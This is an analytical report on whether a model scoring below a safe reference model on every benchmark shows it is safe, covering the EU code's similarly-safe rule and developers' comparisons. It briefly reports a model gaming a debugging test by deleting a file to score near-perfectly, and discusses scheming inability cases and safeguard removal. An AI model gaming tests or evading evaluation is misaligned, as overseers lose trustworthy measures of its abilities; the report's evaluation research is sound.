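# Can being weaker on every benchmark than a safe model establish that a model is safe?

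## The inference and its five premises

Before releasing a large AI model, companies usually test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network on its own. These tests can take weeks or months. It is quicker to compare the new model with an older one that the company has already tested and judged safe. If the new model does worse on every standard measure of ability, it seems to follow that it is safe too, because a weaker model should not be able to do more harm than a stronger one.

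The dominance inference is the step from "the older model is safe and at least as strong on every test" to "the new model is safe". Developers and regulators both use forms of it. It is not valid as it stands, but a few further premises would make it valid. Even where those premises are only roughly true, the inference may still provide considerable evidence.

### Why anyone would skip the tests

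Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model in July, lists what a full assessment draws on: automated evaluations, uplift trials, attempts by outside experts to extract dangerous help, and third-party assessments. Uplift trials are experiments with human participants that measure how much a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine and ordinary software. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Dividing the assisted group's performance by the unassisted group's gives a ratio, where 1 means the model gave no help. Uplift trials are especially slow, and a large one can take months to plan, run and analyse.

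Other parts of the process also take time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a trade-off in which shorter access leaves outside evaluators with little confidence in their results and longer access may delay the release. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months checking a single published safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy.

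Many new models, perhaps most, are weaker than the strongest one their maker already has. Anthropic released three such models in three months of 2026. In May it judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not exceed the capabilities of its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported a similar finding in June, and in July the company judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the strongest model it then offered for general use. Anthropic allows itself to skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a more systematic approach, in which a regression fitted on older models predicts a minor new version's uplift from its public benchmark scores. Researchers would then reserve human trials for spot checks and for cases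 where the predicted uplift is worryingly high.

### Benchmarks, hazards and thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. For example, a benchmark might have a few hundred programming problems and use the percentage solved as the score. A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm. The European Commission's list includes offensive hacking, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, evasion of human oversight, and the automation of AI research. Some benchmarks measure a dangerous capability directly, but many measure ordinary skills such as mathematics or office work.

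Models have such abilities in degrees, so a developer or regulator has to set a danger threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which it requires extra protection. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) work through the example of a software developer who turns against their employer, a power station or similar site. They set the threshold at a model that can, in 10% of attempts, write code that spreads between machines inside the network and does damage, such as wiping a server.

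Anthropic defines its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by the people a model could help or replace. A model passes the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons of catastrophic potential and use them. It passes CB-2 if it can replace the handful of world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as past CB-1 but not CB-2, and admits that the CB-1 call is hard to make with full confidence. OpenAI (2026) likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level of cybersecurity capability it calls Critical.

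The model that already counts as safe is the reference model. The new one, whose safety is in question, is the candidate model.

### The argument written out

R(b) is the reference model's score on a benchmark b, and C(b) is the candidate's. The reference has benchmark dominance over the candidate on a set of benchmarks B if C(b) ≤ R(b) for every b in B. Ties are allowed, but if the candidate loses on nineteen benchmarks and wins by a point on the twentieth, there is no dominance, whatever the averages are. Nobody can run every benchmark that exists or might exist, so "weaker on every benchmark" has to mean every benchmark in some stated set. Adding benchmarks to the set can break dominance but can never create it, so dominance on a short list is easy to find and of little value.

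In full, the dominance inference has five premises:

1. The reference model is safe.
2. The candidate scores no higher than the reference on any benchmark in B.
3. The scores show what each model can do at its best.
4. No dangerous capability can be higher in the candidate unless some benchmark in B is higher too.
5. Whatever made the reference model safe also holds for the candidate.

Therefore the candidate is safe.

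The everyday version of the argument uses only the first two premises, and an invented case shows that these do not entail the conclusion. In this case, all scores run from 0 to 100, and nobody has tested the candidate for the hazard skill.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Untested hazard skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90 | 85 | 20 |
| Candidate model | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Danger threshold | none | none | 40 |

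The reference model is safe, with a hazard score at half the threshold. It dominates the candidate by a wide margin, leading by 20 points on one benchmark and 25 on the other, yet the candidate's hazard score is over the threshold. A larger lead would not rule this out. The candidate could score 10 on both benchmarks and still have a hazard score of 45, because the first two premises don't link hazard scores to benchmark scores.

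Premise 4 links the benchmarks in B to the hazard, and it is false in the invented case. One could instead add a test of the hazardous skill to B. The candidate would then beat the safe model on that test, so it would no longer be weaker on every benchmark, and the false conclusion would not follow. But someone would have to test the candidate on the hazard, which the shortcut is meant to avoid.

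The argument is valid if all five premises hold. Suppose that the candidate has more of some dangerous capability than the reference. By premise 4, it must then be better at something that a benchmark in B measures, and by premise 3, it must score higher on that benchmark. Premise 2 rules that out, so the candidate has no more of any dangerous capability than the reference. If the reference was safe because all its dangerous capabilities were below their thresholds, the candidate's are below them too. But the reference may have been safe for other reasons. Its developer may have trained it to refuse harmful requests or put filters around it (safeguards), or it may not have tended to misbehave (propensity). Low scores are not evidence that the candidate has similar safeguards or a similar propensity, so the argument relies on premise 5 for that.

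A defender of the inference can rely on weaker premises. Premise 3 requires the scores to show each model at its best, but they only need to rank the two models correctly. If poor prompting lowers both models' scores by ten points, the ranking stays the same. It goes wrong when testing underestimates the candidate more than the reference, by enough to reverse their order. Premise 4 is also stronger than necessary, since the candidate's hazard skill only has to be below the threshold, not below the reference's. In the invented case, the reference is 20 points below the threshold, so a candidate with a hazard skill of 39 would be well above the reference and still be safe. The further the reference is below the threshold, the weaker the link between hazards and benchmarks can be, and a statistical claim that dangerous skills mostly rise and fall with general ability might then be enough.

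### Proof and strong evidence

"Establish" can mean prove, so that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. It can also mean provide evidence strong enough to justify a decision, such as leaving out an uplift trial. The dominance inference could fail badly as a proof and still provide strong evidence, so this report tests it on both readings.

Specialists in safety arguments do not usually treat comparison as proof. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted their arguments by type of reasoning. They class the argument that a system resembles a safe one as analogy, and the argument that a system is no worse than some baseline as induction or statistics. They list neither as deductive. One of their examples is a new language model that equals or beats widely used models on safety benchmarks.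 The dominance inference has the same form, but it uses low ability scores instead of high safety scores. Lee and colleagues also found that comparative claims often leave undefined how much assurance the baseline has. In the dominance inference, this omission is a gap in premise 1.

Evidence short of proof can still be very useful. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and that the reference dominates 90% of the safe candidates but only 10% of the dangerous ones. It then dominates 810 safe candidates and 10 dangerous ones, so learning that the reference dominates a candidate lowers the chance that the candidate is dangerous from 1 in 10 to 1 in 82. That is a large drop from a few benchmark runs. Whether it is large enough depends on the harm. A 1 in 82 chance might be acceptable for a tendency to give bad legal advice but would be alarming for help with causing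 a pandemic. The 10% figure, which is the share of dangerous models that score no higher than the reference on any benchmark in B, matters most and is the hardest to obtain.

### What a failed test leaves open

Testing is better at finding abilities than at ruling them out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task shows for certain that a model has the ability, while failing gives testers only a lower bound, because better prompts, extra tools or further training might have brought success. Researchers have no principled way to tell when elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, is complete.

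Two years of work on testing have not solved the problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current tests as not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the worst behaviour found in testing as typically only a lower bound on the worst possible harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that performance depends so heavily on the particular test examples and prompts that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the same point by distinguishing competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it).

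Both halves of the asymmetry have exceptions. A model can succeed at a test without having the capability being tested. Gekker and colleagues describe a model given a debugging task in which the score depended on reproducing the contents of a certain file. The model deleted the file, output nothing and got a nearly perfect score. Models also sometimes pass because the answer was in their training data. Failure, in turn, is some evidence that a model lacks a capability if the testers tried hard enough to elicit it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle settle whether people can misuse a model, provided that the testers are better than any attacker at getting dangerous work out of it. They did not think that the evaluations of 2024 came close to that standard.

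The dominance inference needs an upper bound on the candidate's ability, but a benchmark score gives only a lower bound. A score of 70 for the candidate means "at least 70", and a score of 90 for the reference means "at least 90", so the scores don't settle which model is stronger. If the reference can really reach 95, that only widens its lead, but the candidate might really reach 95 as well. The inference often also needs an upper bound on the reference's hazard skill. If the developer called the reference safe because it failed a set of hazardous tasks, then its score of 20 in the invented table also means "at least 20".

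### Testing the candidate itself

The dominance inference is easy to confuse with a direct inability argument, which also concludes that a model is too weak to be dangerous but does not use a reference model. The developer tests the candidate itself on hazardous tasks, or on harmless stand-ins for them, and concludes from its failures that it is below the danger threshold. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sets out two such arguments about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. One is that the model is not capable of scheming. The other is that it could not cause an unacceptable outcome even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it.

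Google DeepMind made an argument of this sort for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reasoned that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and it used tests on stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* identifies several credible doubts that could change this conclusion. One is based on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth. A model may therefore not need exceptional stealth to cause that much damage.

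So a direct inability argument can fail too, usually because the tasks do not match the hazard or the elicitation was poor. But it would have a fair chance of catching the candidate in the invented table, which has a hazard skill of 45, while the dominance inference would have no chance. The one advantage of the dominance inference is that premise 4, if true, would cover every dangerous capability, whereas direct tests cover only the hazards somebody thought to test. In practice the two arguments overlap, because B may include hazard benchmarks, as the EU's rule on "similarly safe" models requires. The more of them B includes, the less the dominance inference depends on premise 4.

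## How regulators and developers use comparison with a safe model

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a version of the dominance inference in its guidance for the most advanced models. If a company can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, it may skip some of the outside scrutiny that the new model would otherwise need. The code was published on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), and companies that sign it can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed all of it, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

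Companies also compare models under their own rules, and sometimes under no published rule. These comparisons are mostly less strict than the EU's.

### The EU's conditions

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the rule in Appendix 2 of its Safety and Security chapter. A company applies the rule to one "systemic risk" at a time, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Every signatory has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and mass manipulation. A new model may therefore count as similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks, in which case the company gets no relief on cyberattacks.

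The older model has to qualify as a "safe reference model". Normally, the company must have completed the chapter's full risk assessment for it, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. A model that was already on the market when the chapter came out can qualify without these steps. In both cases, the company must know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable. Samwald and colleagues assume that a company knows enough about its own models, and about any model for which it has everything a full assessment would need, including the parameters (the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves). This probably rules out most comparisons with a competitor's closed model.

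The option for older models is weak because a model released in June 2025 can be a safe reference even if nobody has ever assessed it under the chapter. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. An old model may therefore be used as a reference for a new one before anyone has fully assessed the old one. Premise 1 then rests largely on the absence of known problems, which is some evidence of safety for a widely used model but weak evidence about rare catastrophes. The option also matters less as time passes, because an old model can only be a reference for candidates that score about as low as it did.

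For the candidate to count as similarly safe or safer, the company has to meet three more conditions, and all of them apply together:

1. After looking for ways in which the risk could arise, the company does not reasonably foresee any that are materially different from those for the reference.
2. On every relevant benchmark, the candidate scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must be "light-weight" but at least state of the art. The company may disregard minor increases in capability if they do not materially increase the risk.
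3. The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, safeguards or circumstances of use that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

Lower scores are therefore only one of three things a company has to show. Suppose it keeps a strong model on its own servers, behind filters, and wants to publish a weaker one for anyone to download. The weaker model might score lower on every benchmark and still fail, because users could strip out its safeguards. Samwald and colleagues list both how a model is released and how easily its safeguards can be removed as possible sources of risk.

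The chapter does not name the benchmarks, but because the comparison concerns a single risk, those for cyberattacks would presumably include tests of hacking skill, not only tests of mathematics or general knowledge. The company must run the benchmarks under the chapter's ordinary rules for model evaluations, which require state-of-the-art elicitation, at least as good as that of the people likely to misuse the model. This appears to apply even to "light-weight" benchmarks. The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

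Taken together, these clauses cover all five premises of the dominance inference to some extent.

| Premise | What the code requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The reference is safe | A full assessment, or a place on the market before the chapter came out; no grounds for doubt | Older models may never have had a full assessment |
| 2. The candidate scores no higher | Equal or lower scores on relevant benchmarks, apart from error and minor increases | Which benchmarks count, and how large a minor increase can be |
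| 3. Scores show each model at its best | State-of-the-art elicitation | Whether the elicitation was good enough |
| 4. No dangerous capability is higher unless a benchmark score is | Benchmarks relevant to the risk; no new risk scenario | Skills that nobody foresaw or tested |
| 5. Whatever made the reference safe also holds for the candidate | No known difference that would raise the risk | Differences that nobody has looked for |

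Most of the support for premises 4 and 5 has to come from the conditions on risk scenarios and known differences, and both depend on what the company foresees or knows. A company that looks less carefully for differences will know about fewer of them. In the invented case, where the candidate had lower benchmark scores but a hazard skill of 45, the company would pass if it had no test of that skill and no reason to suspect it. It would fail if it ran even a rough test, provided the test ranked the two models correctly. Much therefore depends on the company's choice of benchmarks, which it has to defend to the AI Office.

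### What the status saves

A company that meets the conditions is exempt from several duties. Before release, it does not have to bring in independent external evaluators for the risk in question. After release, it does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It also does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. If all of its models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of its overall safety framework either. Companies normally have to update the Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models, but a model that is similarly safe for every identified risk is exempt.

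As the text is written, the status mainly removes outside checks and leaves the company's own testing in place. The company must still identify and analyse the model's risks before release, send the AI Office a Model Report, and report serious incidents, within two days if the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Model Report must justify the choice of reference model and explain how the candidate meets each condition.

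Others read it more generously. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, imagines a company that trains three models of different sizes at once, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. He says that if the company can demonstrate that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it will have very little to do for them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, would allow a company to run lighter evaluations to confirm that the model stays within established bounds. The company would still have to fully assess any risk for which the model does not qualify, and watch for unexpected abilities. The appendix partly supports this reading, since it mentions parts of the assessment that a company has "exempted and/or reduced".

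If the company still does its own full testing, the comparison only determines whether outsiders check the results, and the company may still find out if the comparison was mistaken. If the company also cuts its own tests, the comparison may be the main evidence that the candidate is safe.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example because an incident shows that its risks were never acceptable. The company then has six months to find another safe reference for the candidate or complete every part of the assessment it had skipped. The appendix does not require the company to withdraw the candidate in the meantime, but other parts of the chapter can require it to act sooner. A serious incident involving a "similar model", a term that includes the reference, is one ground for updating the candidate's Model Report within a reasonable time. If the company finds that the candidate's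 own risks are unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the candidate as necessary.

The appendix may also prevent companies from justifying a model's safety through a long series of comparisons. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled an earlier one has arguably not done that, so it should not be used as the reference for a third. Samwald and colleagues do not say this explicitly, and a company could argue that a permitted exemption still counts as completion.

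### From the draft to practice

The earlier *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) would have required companies to take account of "safe originator models" when they analysed a risk. "Originator" suggests a parent model from which the company made the new one, for instance by further training. The final appendix doesn't require the safe model to be a parent of the new one, so a company can compare two models that it trained separately.

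This may weaken the inference. A model made from a safe parent is likely to share many of its strengths, weaknesses and habits, which gives some reason to believe premises 4 and 5. Two separately trained models with similar scores may have less in common. The final text partly makes up for this by covering known differences in design and propensity, but a difference counts only if the company knows about it. One of the drafters' principles in March was that the code should avoid unnecessary use of proxies. A benchmark score is a proxy for risk, and the surrounding conditions seem intended to limit how far companies can rely on it.

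According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, start on 2 August 2026. Outsiders may find it hard to tell how often companies rely on Appendix 2, because the justification goes to the AI Office and a company that succeeds in claiming the status does not have to publish even a summary of the report that contains it.

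### Comparison with models anyone can download

The code contains a second comparison rule. Companies normally have to protect their models from theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The argument is that stealing the exempt model could cause little extra harm, because the thief would gain little that was not already free. The exemption would therefore apply even if the downloadable model were dangerous.

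Developers use similar reasoning when they decide whether to release their models' parameters. These releases are hard to undo, since nobody can recall every copy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that people should judge such releases by "marginal" risk, the increase or decrease in risk relative to what existing models and other technologies make possible.

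Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is an unusually explicit example. Meta compared Code World Model (CWM), a programming model with 32 billion parameters, with three models that anyone could already download: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. It found that CWM performed comparably to them or worse, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to the existing risk. The report is dated May 2026, but the model's technical report, *CWM* (2025), had already summarised the comparison.

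The cybersecurity results come from a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge and three sets of practical hacking tasks. In the practical tasks, the model had ten 15-minute attempts at each problem and only basic programming tools.

| Test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge (% correct) | 63.6 | 69.0 | 61.4 | 70.5 |
| Cybench hacking contests (solved out of 40) | 10 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
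| Hack the Box practice machines (average % of steps completed) | 41.0 | 53.7 | 41.9 | 54.2 |
| Meta's private exploitation tasks (solved out of 12) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Only Qwen3-Coder dominates CWM on these four benchmarks. CWM beat gpt-oss-120b by 2.2 points on hazardous knowledge, although the difference is within the margins of error, and it solved three more Cybench problems than Llama 4 Maverick. One dominating model is enough for a marginal argument, since an attacker could download Qwen3-Coder instead. But this dominance depends on how finely one divides the tests. On Cybench problems of medium difficulty, CWM's success rate was 11.1% and Qwen3-Coder's was 5.6%, which amounts to two problems against one. If each level of difficulty counted as a separate benchmark, Qwen3-Coder would not dominate CWM. A single problem is no reason to call CWM more dangerous, which is presumably why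 both Meta and the EU code tolerate small exceptions.

Meta chose the three models to represent what was already available, without first establishing that Qwen3-Coder was safe. The comparison therefore replaces premise 1 with the weaker claim that the reference already exists, and it supports only the weaker conclusion that CWM adds little to the existing risk, however large that is. Meta also places CWM itself within the "moderate" level of its safety framework, which the comparison can support only if the other models are no more than moderately risky. CWM's failure to fully break into any of the ten Hack the Box machines is better evidence for that rating.

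The main gap is in premise 3. Meta did not test whether someone could retrain CWM to be better at causing harm. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and it planned to study such retraining in future evaluations. The assumption is doubtful for a model that anyone can download, because one expert could retrain it and share the result with everyone else. But people can also retrain the other three models, so the marginal argument still holds if retraining would improve CWM no more than it would improve them. Meta did not test this additional premise.

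OpenAI made a stricter comparison when it released its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) examined whether gpt-oss pushed the frontier of biological and cyber capabilities, using DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking as baselines. OpenAI retrained its own model as a malicious actor might, but left the baselines unchanged. Because only gpt-oss could gain from retraining, a finding that it was no stronger than the baselines would be more reassuring than the same finding from ordinary scores. OpenAI treated the comparison as one input to the release decision, alongside possible threats and available safeguards.

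### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic has used comparison with its own earlier models to decide how much testing a new one needs. Under the policy in force when it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, a model below the "notably more capable" standard needed no further testing. A model met the standard if its improvement on automated tests in areas relevant to risk was equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines training computation with improvements in method). It also met the standard if six months' worth of further training and better elicitation had accumulated since the last comprehensive assessment.

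Unlike the dominance inference, this rule allowed the candidate to be somewhat stronger than the reference. That is reasonable only while the reference is far below the danger threshold. The six-month limit helped because it kept a series of small improvements from going unexamined indefinitely, and because people get better at eliciting abilities from models that have not changed.

Under the 2026 rule, Anthropic instead compares a new model with the strongest model it already has, and can skip uplift trials if the new model does not advance the capability frontier by going beyond that model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance it. This rule is closer to the dominance inference because the candidate is supposed to be no stronger than the reference. But whether a model advances the frontier is still a judgement about overall capability, and a model can be behind the frontier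 overall while leading on one skill.

The comparison also supports a narrower conclusion, that a model is below a particular capability threshold. If Claude Fable 5 is below Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, showing that Claude Opus 5 is no stronger can help to show that Opus 5 is below it too. The comparison cannot show that Opus 5 is harmless, because Anthropic treats it as past the lower threshold. Safeguards have to deal with what the model can already do, and the comparison provides no evidence that they work.

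### Gemini 3 Flash

Google made a bolder comparison in December 2025, when it released Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper relative of Gemini 3 Pro. In the model card for Flash, Google relied on the safety results for Pro because Flash was "less capable". But Google reported in its launch post that Flash had scored 78% and beaten Pro on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software.

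Pro therefore did not dominate Flash on any set of benchmarks that included SWE-bench Verified. Google may have meant that Flash was less capable on average or on most tests. That could well be true, but it would not satisfy premise 2.

Google could have fixed its argument by narrowing it. It could have said that Pro was far below the danger thresholds and that a small lead in repairing software could not take Flash across them. Or it could have excluded general coding from the comparison and shown that Flash was weaker on the hazard tests themselves. Either argument might have been sound, but each needs evidence beyond the statement that Flash is "less capable". Excluding coding is also hard to justify when the hazard is cyberattacks. Meta gave CWM's coding ability as a reason to examine its hacking skills, since models that are good at coding may be able to automate parts of hacking.

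The model card claimed that Flash was weaker than the safe model, but the launch post reported a coding result on which Flash was stronger. Nothing in this case suggests that Flash was dangerous, and it might still have met the EU's conditions, which concern benchmarks relevant to a particular risk and allow minor increases that do not materially raise that risk. But under the code, Google would have had to explain to the AI Office why the coding result did not matter.

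### GPT-4.1

OpenAI used an even shorter version of the argument in April 2025, when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that the model was "not a frontier model". The phrase implies that stronger models existed but does not identify a reference model or benchmarks, so an outsider cannot check whether any single model was stronger than GPT-4.1 on every benchmark. It also gives no information about GPT-4.1's propensities or safeguards.

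OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 and had good internal evidence about it without publishing a report. In that case, the comparison only justified a decision about what to publish. Everyone else still had to take both the model's weakness and its safety on trust. Developers also published reports late for stronger models. Campos complained in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 had come out long before its system card, and that OpenAI had made o3 available through its deep research tool before publishing a card for it.

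### Where the testing effort goes

The best defence of all these practices is that the capacity for careful testing is limited. Few people can judge whether a model would really help someone make a pathogen, and testing a weaker model leaves them less time for a stronger one. In Campos's example, the company puts most of its effort into Opus, where new dangers are most likely to appear, and applies what it learns to Sonnet and Haiku. If dangerous skills mostly grow with general ability, this will find more of them than dividing the same effort equally among the three. Samwald and colleagues similarly say that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk and that companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

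This is a good reason to test the strongest model first and most thoroughly, but a much weaker reason to skip a particular test of the others, especially a cheap one. Automated hazard benchmarks cost little compared with uplift trials, and they could reveal exceptions that would make the comparison misleading. Weaker models are also often cheaper to use, so they may reach more people. Samwald and colleagues list the number of users as a possible source of risk, so the model with the lower scores could sometimes pose the larger overall risk.

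Another problem with excusing every model that passes the comparison from outside evaluation is that independent evaluators will have little chance to learn how often a dangerous model would pass. How much the comparison proves depends on this rate, and estimating it requires fully assessing some models that have already passed and counting how many turn out to be dangerous. A company or regulator could test a few of the excused models at random and still keep most of the savings. The spot checks that Vaccaro and colleagues propose for uplift trials would serve a similar purpose, but neither Appendix 2 nor METR's template requires random checks.

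## What "safe" means and what a weaker model inherits

Premises 1 and 5, that the reference is safe and that whatever made it safe also holds for the candidate, depend on what "safe" means. Developers use the word in at least four senses:

1. Inability: the model lacks the dangerous ability.
2. Safeguards: the model has the ability, but refusals, filters or access limits stop people from misusing it.
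3. Propensity: the model could do harm but rarely tends to.
4. Acceptable risk: the developer has judged the remaining risk acceptable in a particular setting, such as use by a few trusted partners.

Lower scores are evidence of lower ability, so inability is the only kind of safety they can show a weaker model inherits, and only if the scores are accurate and cover the hazard (premises 3 and 4). The other three kinds of safety depend on how the developer trained the model, what filters it added and who it allowed to use the model. A developer can give a weaker model the same protections, but it has to do so deliberately, and somebody has to check that they work.

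One model can be safe in different senses for different hazards. Anthropic places Claude Opus 5 below its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which means it claims the model lacks the dangerous capability. It treats the model as past the threshold for known weapons, so there it relies on real-time filters, access controls, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and protection against theft. For the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's wishes, Anthropic relies largely on the model's behaviour in tests and in monitored use. A model with lower scores could inherit Opus 5's safety on new weapons, but it could score well below Opus 5 and still be past the threshold for known weapons.

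Good safeguards can also reduce the evidence about a model's ability. When the protections for a threshold are already in place, Anthropic may discuss in less detail whether the model has crossed it. This is reasonable when deciding whether to release that model, but it makes the model a worse reference for judging weaker ones, because outsiders may not learn how far past the threshold it is.

### A filtered reference and a downloadable candidate

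Suppose a company runs a strong model on its own servers behind a filter. Without the filter, the model would give useful help with 80 of 100 harmful requests, and with the filter it helps with 1. The company calls the model safe. It then publishes the parameters of a weaker model, which can help with only 50 of the 100. Anyone can download the weaker model, run it without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing.

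The reference model outscores the candidate on every benchmark, including one that measures the hazard directly with the safeguards off. Yet people can get dangerous help from the candidate 50 times as often. To match the reference's rate of 1 in 100, the candidate would have to be almost incapable of helping, and the reference's safety is no evidence that it is.

Real safeguards can make differences of this size. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known weaknesses in real software. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of them on the first try and Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1%. With safeguards, Opus 4.8 fell to 1.0% and Opus 4.7 to 7.1%. The weaker model reproduced more weaknesses once safeguards were on, because its safeguards blocked less. Reproducing known weaknesses isn't very dangerous, but the same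 reversal could happen with a more dangerous skill.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reach a similar conclusion about release. A model with dangerous abilities that reliably refuses harmful requests may be safe behind a restricted interface, but its developer should not give outsiders direct access. A model without dangerous abilities is probably safe to release either way. They also retrained Meta's Llama 3 models to be purely helpful, and found that the models refused much less but kept their accuracy on a test of hazardous chemistry, so removing a safeguard need not reduce a model's ability.

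An even simpler case involves no difference in ability. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards. Tested without safeguards, the two would tie on every benchmark apart from random variation. The definition of dominance allows ties, so Fable 5.1 dominates Mythos 5.1. If Fable 5.1 is safe for general use, the dominance inference would imply that Mythos 5.1 is too. Premises 2 and 4 hold here because the underlying model is the same, so the fault is in premise 5.

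Developers also adjust safeguards to the model. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same cyber safeguards as Claude Fable 5, except that it let Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code so that customers could write more secure software. That may be sensible for a model much worse than Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting the vulnerabilities it finds. But anyone using Fable 5 as a reference would have to account for the difference, and benchmark scores from tests without safeguards would not reveal it.

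It can be hard to tell from outside whether training or a filter makes a model safe. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology. It estimated each model's knowledge from 3,773 multiple-choice questions, mostly about ordinary background science. An automated attacker then pressed each model for dangerous help over five rounds in 298 scenarios, and the model's defence was scored out of 100. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost equal in knowledge, but Opus 4 scored 89.9 for defence and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2.

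Much of that gap may have come from a filter. Opus 4 returned nothing in 67.8% of turns, which Jin and colleagues attribute to filtering by the service and count as successful refusals. In the 76 scenarios where it replied on every turn, Opus 4 scored only 69.4, though those scenarios may have been unusual in other ways, since the filter probably stopped the most blatant requests. Claude Opus 4.5 returned even more empty replies but still scored 98.8 in the 37 scenarios where it had none, so the model itself seems to have resisted well. If someone published the parameters of both models, people could run them without the filter, and Opus 4.5 might keep most of its defence while Opus 4 might not.

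The scores come from an AI judge that rated defence 23.8 points higher, on average, than three human experts did. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

### Propensity does not follow ability

If weaker models were reliably better behaved, low scores would be indirect evidence of good propensity. The available evidence does not support this.

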